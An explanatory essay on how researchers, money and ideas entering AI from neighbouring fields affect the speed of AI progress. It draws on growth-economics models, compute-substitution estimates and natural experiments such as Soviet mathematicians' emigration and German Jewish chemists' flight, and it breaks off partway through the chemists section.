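# How researchers and money arriving from neighbouring fields affect the pace of AI progress

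## Flows of people, money and ideas into AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the attempt to build computer systems that do things people use their minds for, such as translating a text, recognising a face or proving a theorem. The field's start is usually dated to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and much of what it has used since then came from elsewhere. Statisticians, physicists, psychologists, neuroscientists and mathematicians have moved into AI research or contributed methods to it, and governments and investors have raised and cut its funding several times. An *inflow* is the researchers, money or ideas that enter AI research from outside in a given period. The disciplines that supply inflows are AI's *neighbouring fields*. People have tried to work out how much inflows speed up AI progress using economic theory, history, publication records, company data and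 expert opinion.

### What can flow in

The simplest inflow is a person who changes jobs. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. At the press conference afterwards, he said he was leaving to work on AI safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT (BetaKit, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*). Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, joked that the hire was like taking on Lionel Messi as a project manager. Counting the people who move into AI can mislead, because someone outstanding in one field may be ordinary in the next, at least for a few years.

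The effect on AI progress also depends on what newcomers are hired to do. Google and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, hired three leading economics professors between May and July 2026, according to *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026). They study AI's effect on jobs. They count as an inflow of researchers to AI companies, but their work will do little to make the models more capable.

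Researchers can also contribute to AI without leaving their jobs in other fields. In October 2026, thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss how their profession should respond to AI, and one of their five working groups dealt with collaboration between universities and AI companies. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships between universities, industry and government agencies. A mathematician who spends a day a week working in such a partnership adds to AI research but is still employed by a mathematics department, so a census of AI researchers would probably miss them.

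Money enters AI research when a funder moves it from another programme or when someone raises new funds. The difference matters because a grant moved from neuroscience to AI may deprive AI of some of the ideas that neuroscience would have supplied. Budget lines seldom show which has happened. The US National Science Foundation pays for much of its AI research under a heading called Information and Intelligent Systems, which grew by 530 per cent between 1996 and 2011, including a jump of 60 per cent in 2003 alone. Jonah Sinick and a co-author collected these figures in 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the long-term safety of AI. The totals do not show whether the increase was new money or came at the expense of other programmes. They also include more than AI, since the heading covers three programmes and only one of them, Robust Intelligence,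 is AI in the narrow sense. Sinick and the co-author assumed that it got a third of the total, or about $56 million in 2011.

Ideas can move between fields even when no people or money do. Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have improved in small steps since 2013. In 2020 its efficiency jumped because its developers added methods from neural networks, the learning systems behind most of modern AI. Someone who knew only how many people worked on chess engines would have had no reason to expect the jump. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) use Stockfish as a test case for measuring research productivity in *Estimating Idea Production*, and they warn that counting the researchers in one domain misses spillovers from neighbouring domains.

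### Training, compute, benchmarks and efficiency

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and *training* is the process that sets them. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) describes this process for a large language model, the kind of system that powers a chatbot. The model's basic task is to predict the next word of a text. During training it processes an enormous collection of writing, and at each word a program adjusts the parameters to make the correct next word slightly more probable.

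All this takes *compute*, the computing power that goes into training, testing or running AI systems. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, one elementary piece of arithmetic. For training, Douglas and Verstyuk give the rule

C ~ D × P × T,

where C is the number of operations, D the amount of text, P the number of parameters, and T a small factor for things like the number of passes through the text. Doubling both the text and the size of the model therefore takes about four times the compute. Laboratories also spend compute on trying out ideas, most of which never reach a finished product. This part, *experimental compute*, is an input to research in much the same way as researchers' time.

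A *benchmark* is a standard test with fixed tasks and scoring, so that researchers can compare systems built years apart. In ImageNet, for instance, a program has to name what is in a photograph. Most benchmarks have a ceiling, and once models reach it, the test can't measure further progress. This happened with MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits.

*Training efficiency* is how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. If one year's best method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain benchmark score, and the next year's needs 50, training efficiency has doubled. The measure is popular because it separates better methods from bigger computers, and extra researchers would hopefully produce better methods. Erdil and colleagues describe weaknesses in the measure. Some improvements save far more compute in large models than in small ones, and the compute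 needed to do well on a narrow benchmark can fall sharply while the compute needed for a broad one hardly changes. A single yearly figure for efficiency averages over these differences.

None of these quantities is the same as progress toward *general* AI. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. No benchmark measures that directly, but rising scores on many different tests, reached with less and less compute, are indirect evidence of progress toward it.

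A count of papers is much weaker evidence. Douglas and Verstyuk tracked several measures of AI output over decades and found that the number of papers doubled about every ten years, while benchmark measures doubled every two and a half to three. That contrast calls for caution, since how fast an index of test scores doubles depends on how the index is built. But paper counts also mislead about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. According to the 2014 MIRI figures, the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, then grew by only about half every five years between 1995 and 2010. Judging by paper counts, the field was slowing in 2010, just before neural networks transformed it.

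Paper counts are a particularly bad guide to the effect of inflows, because researchers who move to industry often publish much less. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. Those who moved permanently from universities to industry published 65 per cent fewer papers a year afterwards and took out many more patents. By 2019 industry employed 68 per cent of the AI researchers in the data but produced only around a third of the papers. The number of papers could therefore fall when many scientists join AI companies.

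### How the question entered forecasting

Many early forecasts of AI extrapolated from the progress made in past decades to the decades to come. In a 2014 study, Sinick and a co-author argued that calendar years are the wrong unit, because a field of 5,000 researchers puts in as much working time in one year as a field of 100 does in fifty. They proposed three better measures: funding, computing power, and *quality-adjusted researcher years*, the total time researchers have spent on AI, weighted by the quality of each person's work. A footnote added theoretical progress imported from other fields, such as methods from statistics, which is an early statement of the idea that forecasts should include inflows from neighbouring fields.

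The proposed measures proved hard to apply. AI accounted for about 10 per cent of computer science publications, or 20 per cent with related subjects such as computer vision included. Counting organisations instead gave 63 per cent, or 192 per cent with the related subjects, which is impossible for a share. The best available check on quality was the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with six of the 46 awards going to AI work. That is close to AI's share of publications, which gives some reason to think AI research was about as good as the rest of computer science, but so few prizes over half a century cannot show whether quality was rising or falling. The study gave no estimate of how fast the number of AI researchers was growing and described its data as too thin for a firm conclusion.

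AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, lists the same gaps among the open questions in *Possible Empirical Investigations*. The list includes the size of the field adjusted for quality (perhaps by examining a small random sample of research in depth), the ratio of spending on hardware to spending on researchers, and the role of neuroscience, which the group suspected was minimal.

Davidson's report of 2021 shows how much the choice of clock can matter. Davidson treats the search for AGI as a long series of trials, all of them failures so far, and asks how likely a success is by the end of 2036. Suppose that a trial is a calendar year, that the trials began in 1956, and that the first had a 1 in 300 chance of success. Each failure then lowers the odds a little, so that after n failures the chance on the next trial is 1/(300 + n). The chance of at least one success in the following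 m trials works out as

m / (299 + n + m).

With 65 failed years behind and 16 to go, that is 16/380, or about 4 per cent.

In the version that uses researchers, one trial is a 1 per cent increase in all the researcher-years spent on AI so far, according to a short guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group. Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11 per cent a year until 2036, which gives roughly ten trials per calendar year and raises the central estimate to 8 per cent. When trials are based on compute instead, the estimate is 15 per cent, although part of that rise comes from giving weight to a later starting date for serious work on AGI.

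The percentages are five years old and, as Davidson says, rest on subjective choices, but comparing them is still instructive. Given the same record of failure, a forecast based on research inputs gives two to four times the odds of AGI that one based on calendar time does. But the method assumes that more researchers bring AGI closer, so it cannot test whether the extra people caused the field's progress. It also doesn't measure whether a physicist who retrains at forty contributes as much as someone who has worked on neural networks since graduate school.

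In one essay, MIRI put forward the *AI speedup thesis*, which holds that AI systems that match humans at science and technology will probably cause a period of unusually rapid improvement in AI, result from one, or both. MIRI gives four reasons. First, AI that automates science and engineering can also automate some AI research. Second, if AGI is very hard to build, technologies that speed up research may well arrive before it does. Third, progress may come in jumps, for instance when a new insight is combined with hardware that has been getting cheaper. Fourth, as AI becomes more capable, more people will take an interest and invest in it, especially if rivals start to race.

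MIRI used this to argue that AI safety research should not wait until advanced AI looks close. If capabilities speed up more than safety work does, people who wait will have less time than they think, and less time between learning how the systems work and having to make them safe. MIRI granted that interest in safety might grow too, but expected money for capabilities to grow alongside it. MIRI's thesis does not imply that AGI is near, since two of the four reasons, the difficulty of the problem and the tendency of progress to come in jumps, are just as compatible with AGI being further off than most researchers expect.

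Only the essay's argument from growing interest concerns inflows. According to this argument, progress attracts people and money, which then produce more progress. The first step is easy to believe, but the essay offers no evidence on the strength of the second. If the second step fails, a rush of investment would make the field larger and more expensive but no faster.

### Which way the cause runs

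Because AI progress attracts people and money, it is very hard to measure how much they speed up progress in turn. Akcigit and colleagues found that the earnings of the top 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, after inflation. The surge coincided with AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012. Moves from universities to companies sped up around the time of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This timing suggests, but does not prove, that the breakthroughs came first and the money and people followed. Mathematicians also responded to AI progress in 2026. Tsimerman went to OpenAI because he regards AI safety as the most important question of our time, and the Harvard summit met because AI was already changing mathematics.

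Economists have known about this problem in the study of firms since the 1940s. A factory manager who sees that a plant is unusually productive will hire more workers, so a statistician who compares staff with output will credit the new workers with productivity the plant already had. *Production function estimation using subjective expectations data* (2024) explains that ordinary regression is unreliable when a firm's productivity influences how many inputs it chooses but the statistician can't observe that productivity.

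A small calculation shows how bad it can get. Let x be the growth in the number of AI researchers in a year and g the growth in AI's capabilities, with

g = b·x + u.

Here b is the true effect of extra researchers, and u stands for everything else that makes a year good, such as a lucky idea or cheaper chips. Suppose that good years also draw people in, so that x = v + k·u, where v is the part of the growth in researchers that has nothing to do with how AI is doing. A regression of g on x will then, on average, report not b but

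b + k·Var(u)/Var(x),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity swings from year to year. Set b to zero, so that the newcomers contribute nothing at all, let k be 1, and let u and v vary equally. The regression will still report an effect of 0.5: half a per cent more progress for every extra per cent of researchers. The error can also run the other way. If funders spend most heavily when progress is slow, in order to get it moving again, k is negative and the regression makes the newcomers look less useful than they are.

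Whether an inflow of people and money came before or after AI progress is only limited evidence of which caused the other. Investors and graduate students try to get in early, so they often arrive before the progress they expect, and their arrival then looks like its cause. More data of the same kind will not fix this, but it would help to study an inflow that began for reasons unrelated to how well AI was doing, as when a war or the collapse of a government scatters a country's scientists. Economists call such an event a *natural experiment*, and most of the good ones come from sciences other than AI.

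## How more researchers and money should change the speed of discovery

A natural experiment is easier to interpret with a prediction of how much an inflow of researchers and money should speed up research, and for how long. Growth economists have a standard equation for this. In its simplest form, it implies that an inflow moves a field ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but that the extra speed wears off.

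### The idea production function

An *idea production function* gives the speed of progress in a technology from two things: how much research people are doing, and how far the technology has already come. The economist Charles Jones proposed the usual version in 1995 for whole economies, and Erdil and colleagues apply it to software such as chess engines:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI is often measured by training efficiency. Its growth rate is a percentage, so a technology that doubles every year has a constant growth rate. S is *research effort*, the total input to research, counted either as people or as a weighted mix of people and compute. The constant θ (theta) stands for everything else that affects how well research goes.

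The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. Economists set λ below 1 to allow for duplication, which they call "stepping on toes", because two teams often chase the same idea without knowing it. With λ at 0.75, doubling the number of researchers gives 68 per cent more progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues noted in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) that there is no agreed value, and cited one economist who considered values above 1 on the grounds that researchers help each other. They also expected λ to be lower in the short run, because a field that doubles in a single year will probably waste more effort on duplication than one that doubles gradually.

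Whether the extra speed from an inflow lasts depends on the exponent β (beta), which describes how past advances affect future progress. If β is positive, each advance makes the next one harder to find. If β is zero, past advances have no effect, so a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate indefinitely, and a permanent increase in their number raises that rate permanently. If β is negative, each advance makes the next one easier, and progress accelerates even when nobody joins.

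### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Many models of economic growth assume that β is zero. Bloom and colleagues tested this by calculating *research productivity*, the yearly growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If β were zero, research productivity would stay constant. For the number of researchers, they used the number of people that research spending could have hired at the average pay of male college graduates.

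The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which is steady growth of 35 per cent a year. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of researchers behind it rose 18-fold. If research productivity had stayed constant, chips would have been improving 18 times as fast by the end of that period, but they were still improving at about the same rate as in 1971. The size of the increase in researchers depends on whose research spending is counted, but the main alternatives still range from 8-fold to 26-fold.

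For the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while productivity growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Such declines are very common but have exceptions. Research productivity for cotton rose slightly on one of two measures, and in cancer research it rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell.

Research productivity has fallen across the whole economy, even with new areas included. This counts against the reasonable objection that progress comes mainly from opening up new areas, which keep research as a whole productive as each old one runs dry. However, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the average ability of researchers fell substantially as the research sector grew, because the people best suited to research were already in it. If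 they are right, a good part of the measured decline is a one-time effect of expansion and is not evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

Spillovers from neighbouring fields also affect the measurement. If a discovery in materials science improves computer chips, chip research looks more productive than it was. Bloom and colleagues conclude that such spillovers cannot explain a decline in research productivity. That is right if the spillovers stayed the same or grew. But if chip makers borrowed more from other sciences in 1971 than in 2014, the drop in borrowing could explain part of the decline.

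Dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology grows gives an estimate of β. For chips, that is about 7 per cent divided by 35 per cent, or 0.2, compared with 3.4 for the whole economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn. By this measure, ideas get harder to find more slowly in chips than in corn or the whole economy. Research productivity in chips still fell fast because companies kept adding researchers and the technology advanced so far.

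These figures imply that, if λ is 1, a permanent 20 per cent increase in researchers would eventually make chips about two and a half times as dense as they would otherwise have been, but would raise the productivity of the whole economy by only 5 or 6 per cent. Some of the gap arises because A measures a different thing in each case.

### What a 20 per cent inflow buys

The two exponents combine into a single number. Suppose a technology is growing at a steady rate. The right-hand side of the equation must then be steady too, so the push from growing research effort has to cancel the drag from ideas getting harder to find:

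λ × (growth of S) = β × (growth of A).

Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = (growth of A)/(growth of S).

Economists call r the *returns to research effort*. When research effort rises by 1 per cent, the level of technology eventually rises by r per cent.

If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.6, then r = 1.25. These values are illustrative, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates an r of about 1 for AI from rough growth rates. If research effort jumps by 20 per cent and stays 20 per cent above the path it would otherwise have followed, progress immediately becomes about 15 per cent faster (1.2^0.75 ≈ 1.147).

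The extra speed pushes A above its old path, and a higher A makes the next idea harder to find. The gain in speed disappears once A^β is the same 14.7 per cent above its old path. A is then 1.2^1.25 = 1.256 times what it would have been, so the field has technology about 26 per cent better but progresses at its old rate.

To turn this into time, suppose that training efficiency would have tripled every year anyway. That is the rate Cunningham and colleagues use for improvements in how language models are trained. The inflow then works out as follows:

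| Time since the inflow | Extra speed | Extra level of technology | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0% | 0 weeks |
| 1 year | 7% | 12% | 5 weeks |
| 2 years | 4% | 19% | 8 weeks |
| 3 years | 2% | 22% | 9 weeks |
| Long run | 0% | 26% | 11 weeks |

A permanent 20 per cent increase in researchers brings everything forward by only ten to eleven weeks, because the field in this example is growing extremely fast. For efficiency to triple every year with r at 1.25, research effort has to grow 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate it grows by 20 per cent in ten to eleven weeks.

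This is no coincidence. The head start is the logarithm of the extra technology divided by its growth rate, which is r × ln(1.2)/(growth of A). Since the growth of A is itself r times the growth of S, r cancels out:

head start = ln(1.2)/(growth of S).

On a steady path, an inflow brings progress forward by exactly the time the field would have taken to grow that much by itself, whatever λ and β are and however one measures technology. An inflow that adds 20 per cent to research effort therefore brings progress forward by much more in a field that grows slowly. If research effort grows by 11 per cent a year, the rate Davidson assumed for the number of AI researchers, it brings progress forward by 21 months.

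All this assumes that research effort stays 20 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, for instance because the newcomers train students and attract followers at the same rate as everyone else. If they are a fixed number of extra people, they soon make up only a small share of the growing field. With the same figures as before, their contribution peaks after about sixteen months, when technology is 8 per cent ahead of its old path, a head start of less than four weeks. That lead then shrinks towards zero.

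### When people are only half of research effort

Research effort in AI includes experimental compute as well as people, so Cunningham and colleagues measure its growth as an average of the growth in each, weighted by what companies spend on them. The reasoning is that a company that could make more progress by moving a dollar from chips to salaries would already have done so. Its spending on each input therefore shows roughly how much a little more of that input would help, or at least how much the company thinks it would.

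If people make up half of the spending, 20 per cent more people multiply research effort by the square root of 1.2, an increase of 9.5 per cent. Progress speeds up by 7 per cent at first, technology ends up 12 per cent better, and the head start falls to between five and six weeks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are only about a third of the cost of training a model. At that share, the head start would fall below four weeks.

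By this arithmetic, money looks more useful than people, as long as prices stay where they are. A budget that grows by 20 per cent can then buy 20 per cent more staff and 20 per cent more computing, which gives the full eleven weeks. But an inflow of money tends to push prices up, because only so many people know how to train a large model and it takes years to produce more. If a budget rises by 20 per cent and pay rises by 10 per cent, the money buys only 9 per cent more researchers. In the worst case, it buys no more researchers and only raises the pay of existing ones. The steep rise in top AI researchers' earnings at least fits this account.

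Erdil and colleagues also warn that doubling spending need not double the amount of research. Dividing spending by graduate wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, corrects for some of this. The correction would be far from complete in AI if researchers' pay rose much faster than other graduates' pay, because it would count the higher pay as extra researchers.

Neighbouring fields add to the supply of AI researchers. If physicists and statisticians can retrain in a year or two, a sudden increase in AI funding will raise pay less and buy more research than it would if retraining took longer. Money and people from outside should therefore speed up research more together than either would alone.

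### Can more people make up for too few computers?

The half-and-half calculation assumes that people and computing can replace each other to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up fairly well for a shortage of computing, for instance by designing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on small models first. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. If it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing.

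Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula for this. With people and compute weighted equally, it is

S = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

K is research compute and L is the number of researchers. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square-root rule used above. Suppose the two inputs start in balance and the number of researchers rises by 20 per cent. With σ at 2.58, research effort rises by 9.8 per cent, only slightly more than the 9.1 per cent rise with σ at 0.5.

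The value of σ matters more when the inflow is large. Ten times as many researchers would raise research effort 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, but only 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5, and at 0.5 no number of researchers could more than double it. The debate about computing bottlenecks is mostly about what happens when companies can run millions of AI systems as researchers, so it matters less for a few thousand physicists changing jobs, unless σ is very close to zero.

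Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, pay and computing for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, and the companies shifted a great deal from people to computing in response. The size of that shift gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing.

But a laboratory may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as its best ones. Those models have grown so fast that each full-size test became more expensive relative to salaries, even as computing got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

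The two estimates rest on 27 data points and the strong assumption that every company's research computing was always a third of what it used for training. This assumption is especially a problem for the second estimate, because it implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu are rightly cautious about both results. Depending on the estimate, a 20 per cent increase in researchers could raise research effort by almost 10 per cent or not at all.

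Computing can also hold back progress after the research is done, since improvements that mainly help large models are of little use until the machines get bigger. Cunningham and colleagues sketch an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the efficiency of the methods and T is the compute available for training. As long as A is smaller than T, better methods produce better models. Once A has overtaken T, further ideas add nothing until someone builds a larger computer. In that situation even a brilliant group of newcomers would have no visible effect for a while, and their ideas might get the credit years later or not at all.

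### Who the newcomers are

Researchers differ enormously in how much they produce, which a head count ignores. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* uses a nationally representative survey of professors to infer how productive they believe they are from how much they would give up for more research funding or time. The resulting distribution is highly skewed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that in some fields exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers.

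That figure is based mostly on citations, which probably exaggerate the gap, because papers are cited partly for already being famous. The paper also describes a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat the rest of the world playing as a team. Four world-class players suggested moves, and tens of thousands of people voted on them. The game may be a poor guide to research, because voting on moves is an unusually bad way to combine many people's efforts, and research teams can divide up their work.

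Suppose that a field has 1,000 researchers and that ten of them do half of the valuable work. Two more people as good as those ten would add 10 per cent to research effort, as would about 200 ordinary researchers. A 20 per cent increase in the number of researchers could therefore add much less than 20 per cent to research effort, or several times more, depending on who joins.

Ekerdt and Wu's argument suggests that late arrivals are usually weaker, because the most suitable people join first. This may not apply to people from neighbouring fields. A good physicist who stayed out of AI until 2015 probably did so because physics was more interesting or AI paid too little, not because AI laboratories had turned them down. When conditions change, a field can suddenly attract people as able as its founders, though they may need years to learn what others in the field already know.

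How much a newcomer can contribute also depends on what the field is short of. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as many tasks that complement each other, so extra work on one does little to make up for too little work on another. On that view, a hundred theorists will do little for a laboratory that is short of engineers, while a few people who know how to keep ten thousand chips running could speed up everyone else's work.

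### New combinations of ideas

In the arguments so far, newcomers help by adding work, but another tradition holds that they help because they know things the field does not. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described innovation as "new combinations" in the early twentieth century, and Weitzman (1998) modelled this idea in *Recombinant Growth*. In the model, new ideas come from crossing old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to get better varieties.

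Outsiders could matter a lot because they bring methods that can be combined with the ones a field already has. A field with 100 methods can combine them in 4,950 pairs. Hiring another thousand people who know the same methods adds no new pairs, but a handful of outsiders with 50 unfamiliar methods would add 5,000 pairs that join an old method to a new one and 1,225 pairs of new methods. That would more than double the number of possible pairs, to 11,175.

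Most combinations of ideas are worthless, and someone has to find the good ones. *Recombinant Growth* argues that the ultimate limit on growth lies less in thinking of new ideas than in turning an abundance of possible ideas into something usable. That work requires many researchers and, in AI, many computers. The number of researchers therefore matters more in this theory than it first appears, because a field needs outsiders to add possible combinations and insiders to work through them.

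*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives another reason not to expect too much from the number of combinations. It treats every possible set of ingredients as a recipe, so n ingredients make 2^n recipes. If very good recipes are exponentially rare, the quality of the best one rises only with the logarithm of the number of recipes, and so in proportion to n. Ten new ingredients multiply the number of recipes by about a thousand but improve the best recipe by only a modest, fixed amount. In this model, outsiders who bring 10 per cent more ingredients improve the best recipe by only about 10 per cent.

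In the idea production function, useful outside knowledge would raise θ. If a statistician brings a method that makes every researcher in the field 15 per cent more productive, the effect on progress is the same as from the 20 per cent inflow in the example above, but only one person has joined. Counting researchers would not reveal the cause, as with Stockfish's jump in 2020.

The evidence on recombination is mixed. *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) examined tens of millions of papers and patents with a model that predicts which topics and which journals will appear together. Work with combinations the model rated unlikely was more likely to be among the most cited 10 per cent. An earlier version, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019), reports that most such breakthroughs happen when researchers from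 one field unexpectedly solve a problem in a distant one. This suggests that researchers from neighbouring fields matter for what they know.

But Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, found almost the reverse in 41 million papers. Papers that combined distant fields were less likely to displace earlier work. A paper displaces earlier work when later authors cite it and stop citing what came before. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA did this to an extreme degree, while the 2001 draft of the human genome hardly did it at all. Li, Lin and Wu also cite a study of 2,384 nanotechnology patents, in which the truly new topics came mostly from people searching within their own area.

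These findings are compatible. A paper can attract many citations by carrying a successful idea into a new area, which makes the idea more dominant. Li and colleagues think most unusual combinations do this. An outsider to AI might bring a powerful tool that everyone adopts, without overturning the field's main ideas. Such a tool could greatly raise training efficiency, so outsiders may be important even if their work scores low on displacement. But the low score is evidence against the hope that mixing disciplines will reliably produce the next revolution.

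Some of the studies that Li and colleagues review found that teams from several disciplines do better when their members have worked together before. If so, the benefits of mixing disciplines come slowly, and someone who measures the effects of an inflow of researchers after two years may miss most of them.

### Three rival predictions

These theories lead to different expectations about what happens when an inflow arrives.

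If the number of researchers sets the pace, progress should speed up soon after people join, by a little less than their share of the field, and the extra speed should fade. It should not matter much whether they trained in physics, statistics or AI, provided they are equally able and have had time to learn the basics. When people leave, progress should slow in the same way.

If computing power limits the pace of AI progress, adding researchers should do little to speed it up where computers are scarce. Progress should rise with chip purchases, and money should help mainly by paying for them. Newcomers could still speed up research that needs little computing, or find ways to use less of it.

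If the pace of discovery depends mainly on the variety of researchers' backgrounds, a few people from a distant field should sometimes matter more than a thousand more graduates of the same AI courses, who should add rather little. The newcomers' effect should appear in jumps, after a delay, and mostly on problems their old field taught them to solve.

More than one of these predictions can be true, and their relative importance may change over time. An AI boom is a poor test of them because money, researchers, chips and outsiders all arrive at once. The predictions are easier to tell apart when only one of these arrives. For example, refugee scientists may bring their knowledge to a new country but no equipment, or a government may double a research budget before anyone has had time to train more researchers.

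## What happened in other sciences when people or money arrived

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For most of the Soviet period, the country's mathematicians had little contact with the West. The authorities opened their letters to foreign colleagues and required special permission to publish abroad. When the state collapsed in the early 1990s, more than a thousand mathematicians emigrated. The collapse makes a good natural experiment because hardly anyone had foreseen it and it had nothing to do with how well American mathematics was doing.

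Isolation had led American and Soviet mathematicians to specialise in different subjects. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one in integral equations, and only 0.06 in statistics. An American who worked on integral equations therefore gained many new colleagues and rivals, while a statistician gained almost none. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) scored 29,392 American mathematicians on how closely their earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of subjects, then compared how the output of high and low scorers changed after 1992. This comparison excludes the effect of anything that affected all mathematicians alike, such as a recession.

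Only 336 of the émigrés settled in the United States, about one for every 87 American mathematicians, but between 1992 and 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, against 7 for the Americans. In the subjects where Soviet mathematics had been strongest, their output was about 12 per cent of the American total.

American mathematicians who competed with the Soviets published less. Borjas and Doran estimate that someone whose earlier work matched the Soviet mix of research fields perfectly would publish 0.13 fewer papers a year than someone whose work was unrelated to it, or 2.2 fewer over 17 years. They describe this as a fall of about a third, but it applies to an extreme case. Among American thesis advisers, the average correlation with the Soviet mix was only 0.09, which implies a loss of about a fifth of a paper over those 17 years.

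The quarter of Americans with the greatest overlap also wrote about 15 to 20 per cent fewer highly cited papers. Those who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this decline but did not produce more highly cited work than before. Young mathematicians suffered most, and many moved to lesser universities or stopped publishing.

For the pace of progress, the total number of papers matters more than who wrote them. Borjas and Doran estimated in two ways how many papers would have appeared without the influx. For 1992–99 they extrapolated from the Americans' records before 1992, and for 1992–2008 they used a model fitted to the whole period.

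| Papers per year | Predicted without émigrés | Published by Americans | Published by émigrés | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–99 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | 9,246 |
| 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 432 | 7,831 |

Neither total differs significantly from the prediction, and Borjas and Doran conclude that there is no evidence that the émigrés greatly enlarged American mathematics. The estimate for 1992–99 supports the stronger conclusion that the émigrés' 371 papers did not simply add to everyone else's, because its 95 per cent margin of error runs from about 610 papers below the prediction to about 140 above it. The estimate for 1992–2008 is much less clear. Its margin runs from about 40 papers below the prediction to 610 above it, which is compatible with the émigrés having displaced nobody overall. The evidence that the émigrés harmed their closest competitors is much stronger than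 the evidence that the field gained nothing.

Paper counts are also an awkward measure, because journals have a limited number of pages, so the total could not have risen much however good the newcomers were. Citations were about 4 per cent above the prediction, which is again not statistically significant.

Some benefits would not appear in either count. The share of American citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled after 1990. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then he met a Soviet visitor who knew a whole literature on such problems. The recombination theory predicts this kind of benefit, but this is only one anecdote.

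The number of jobs barely changed. Doctorate-granting mathematics departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American mathematics, and all of them refused. With so few new posts, departments that hired an émigré usually did so instead of hiring an American.

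Both jobs and journal space were limited. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were larger where more émigrés settled and where local mathematicians published in internationally shared journals. Soviet mathematicians who never emigrated could also compete for space in those journals. Ten countries are too few to tell how much each kind of competition mattered.

AI companies can raise money and create jobs in a way that mathematics departments could not, but they cannot expand their compute quickly. A newcomer who needs a thousand chips for an experiment may have to take them from a colleague, much as a Soviet émigré took a job from an American. The Soviet case is therefore a better guide to AI when chips are scarce than when companies can easily buy more.

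### German Jewish chemists and American patents

In April 1933, the new Nazi government ordered that Jewish civil servants, including university professors, be dismissed. Of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers in Germany and Austria, 93 had lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of those went on to work in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) used patents to estimate their effect.

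Moser and colleagues compared patenting by US inventors across the US Patent Office's technology classes. At least one émigré held a patent in 60 of the classes. The comparison group was another 106 classes in which other German academic chemists held patents but none of the émigrés did. The counts excluded the émigrés' own patents.

Before 1933, US inventors received 149 patents a year in the average émigré class and 218 in the average comparison class. Afterwards they received 287 a year in the average émigré class and 249 in the average comparison class. After adjusting for factors such as the age of each technology, the émigré classes gained 75 more patents a year than the comparison classes, an increase of 31 per cent. Classes with several émigré patents gained more than classes with only one, as one would expect if the émigrés caused the increase.

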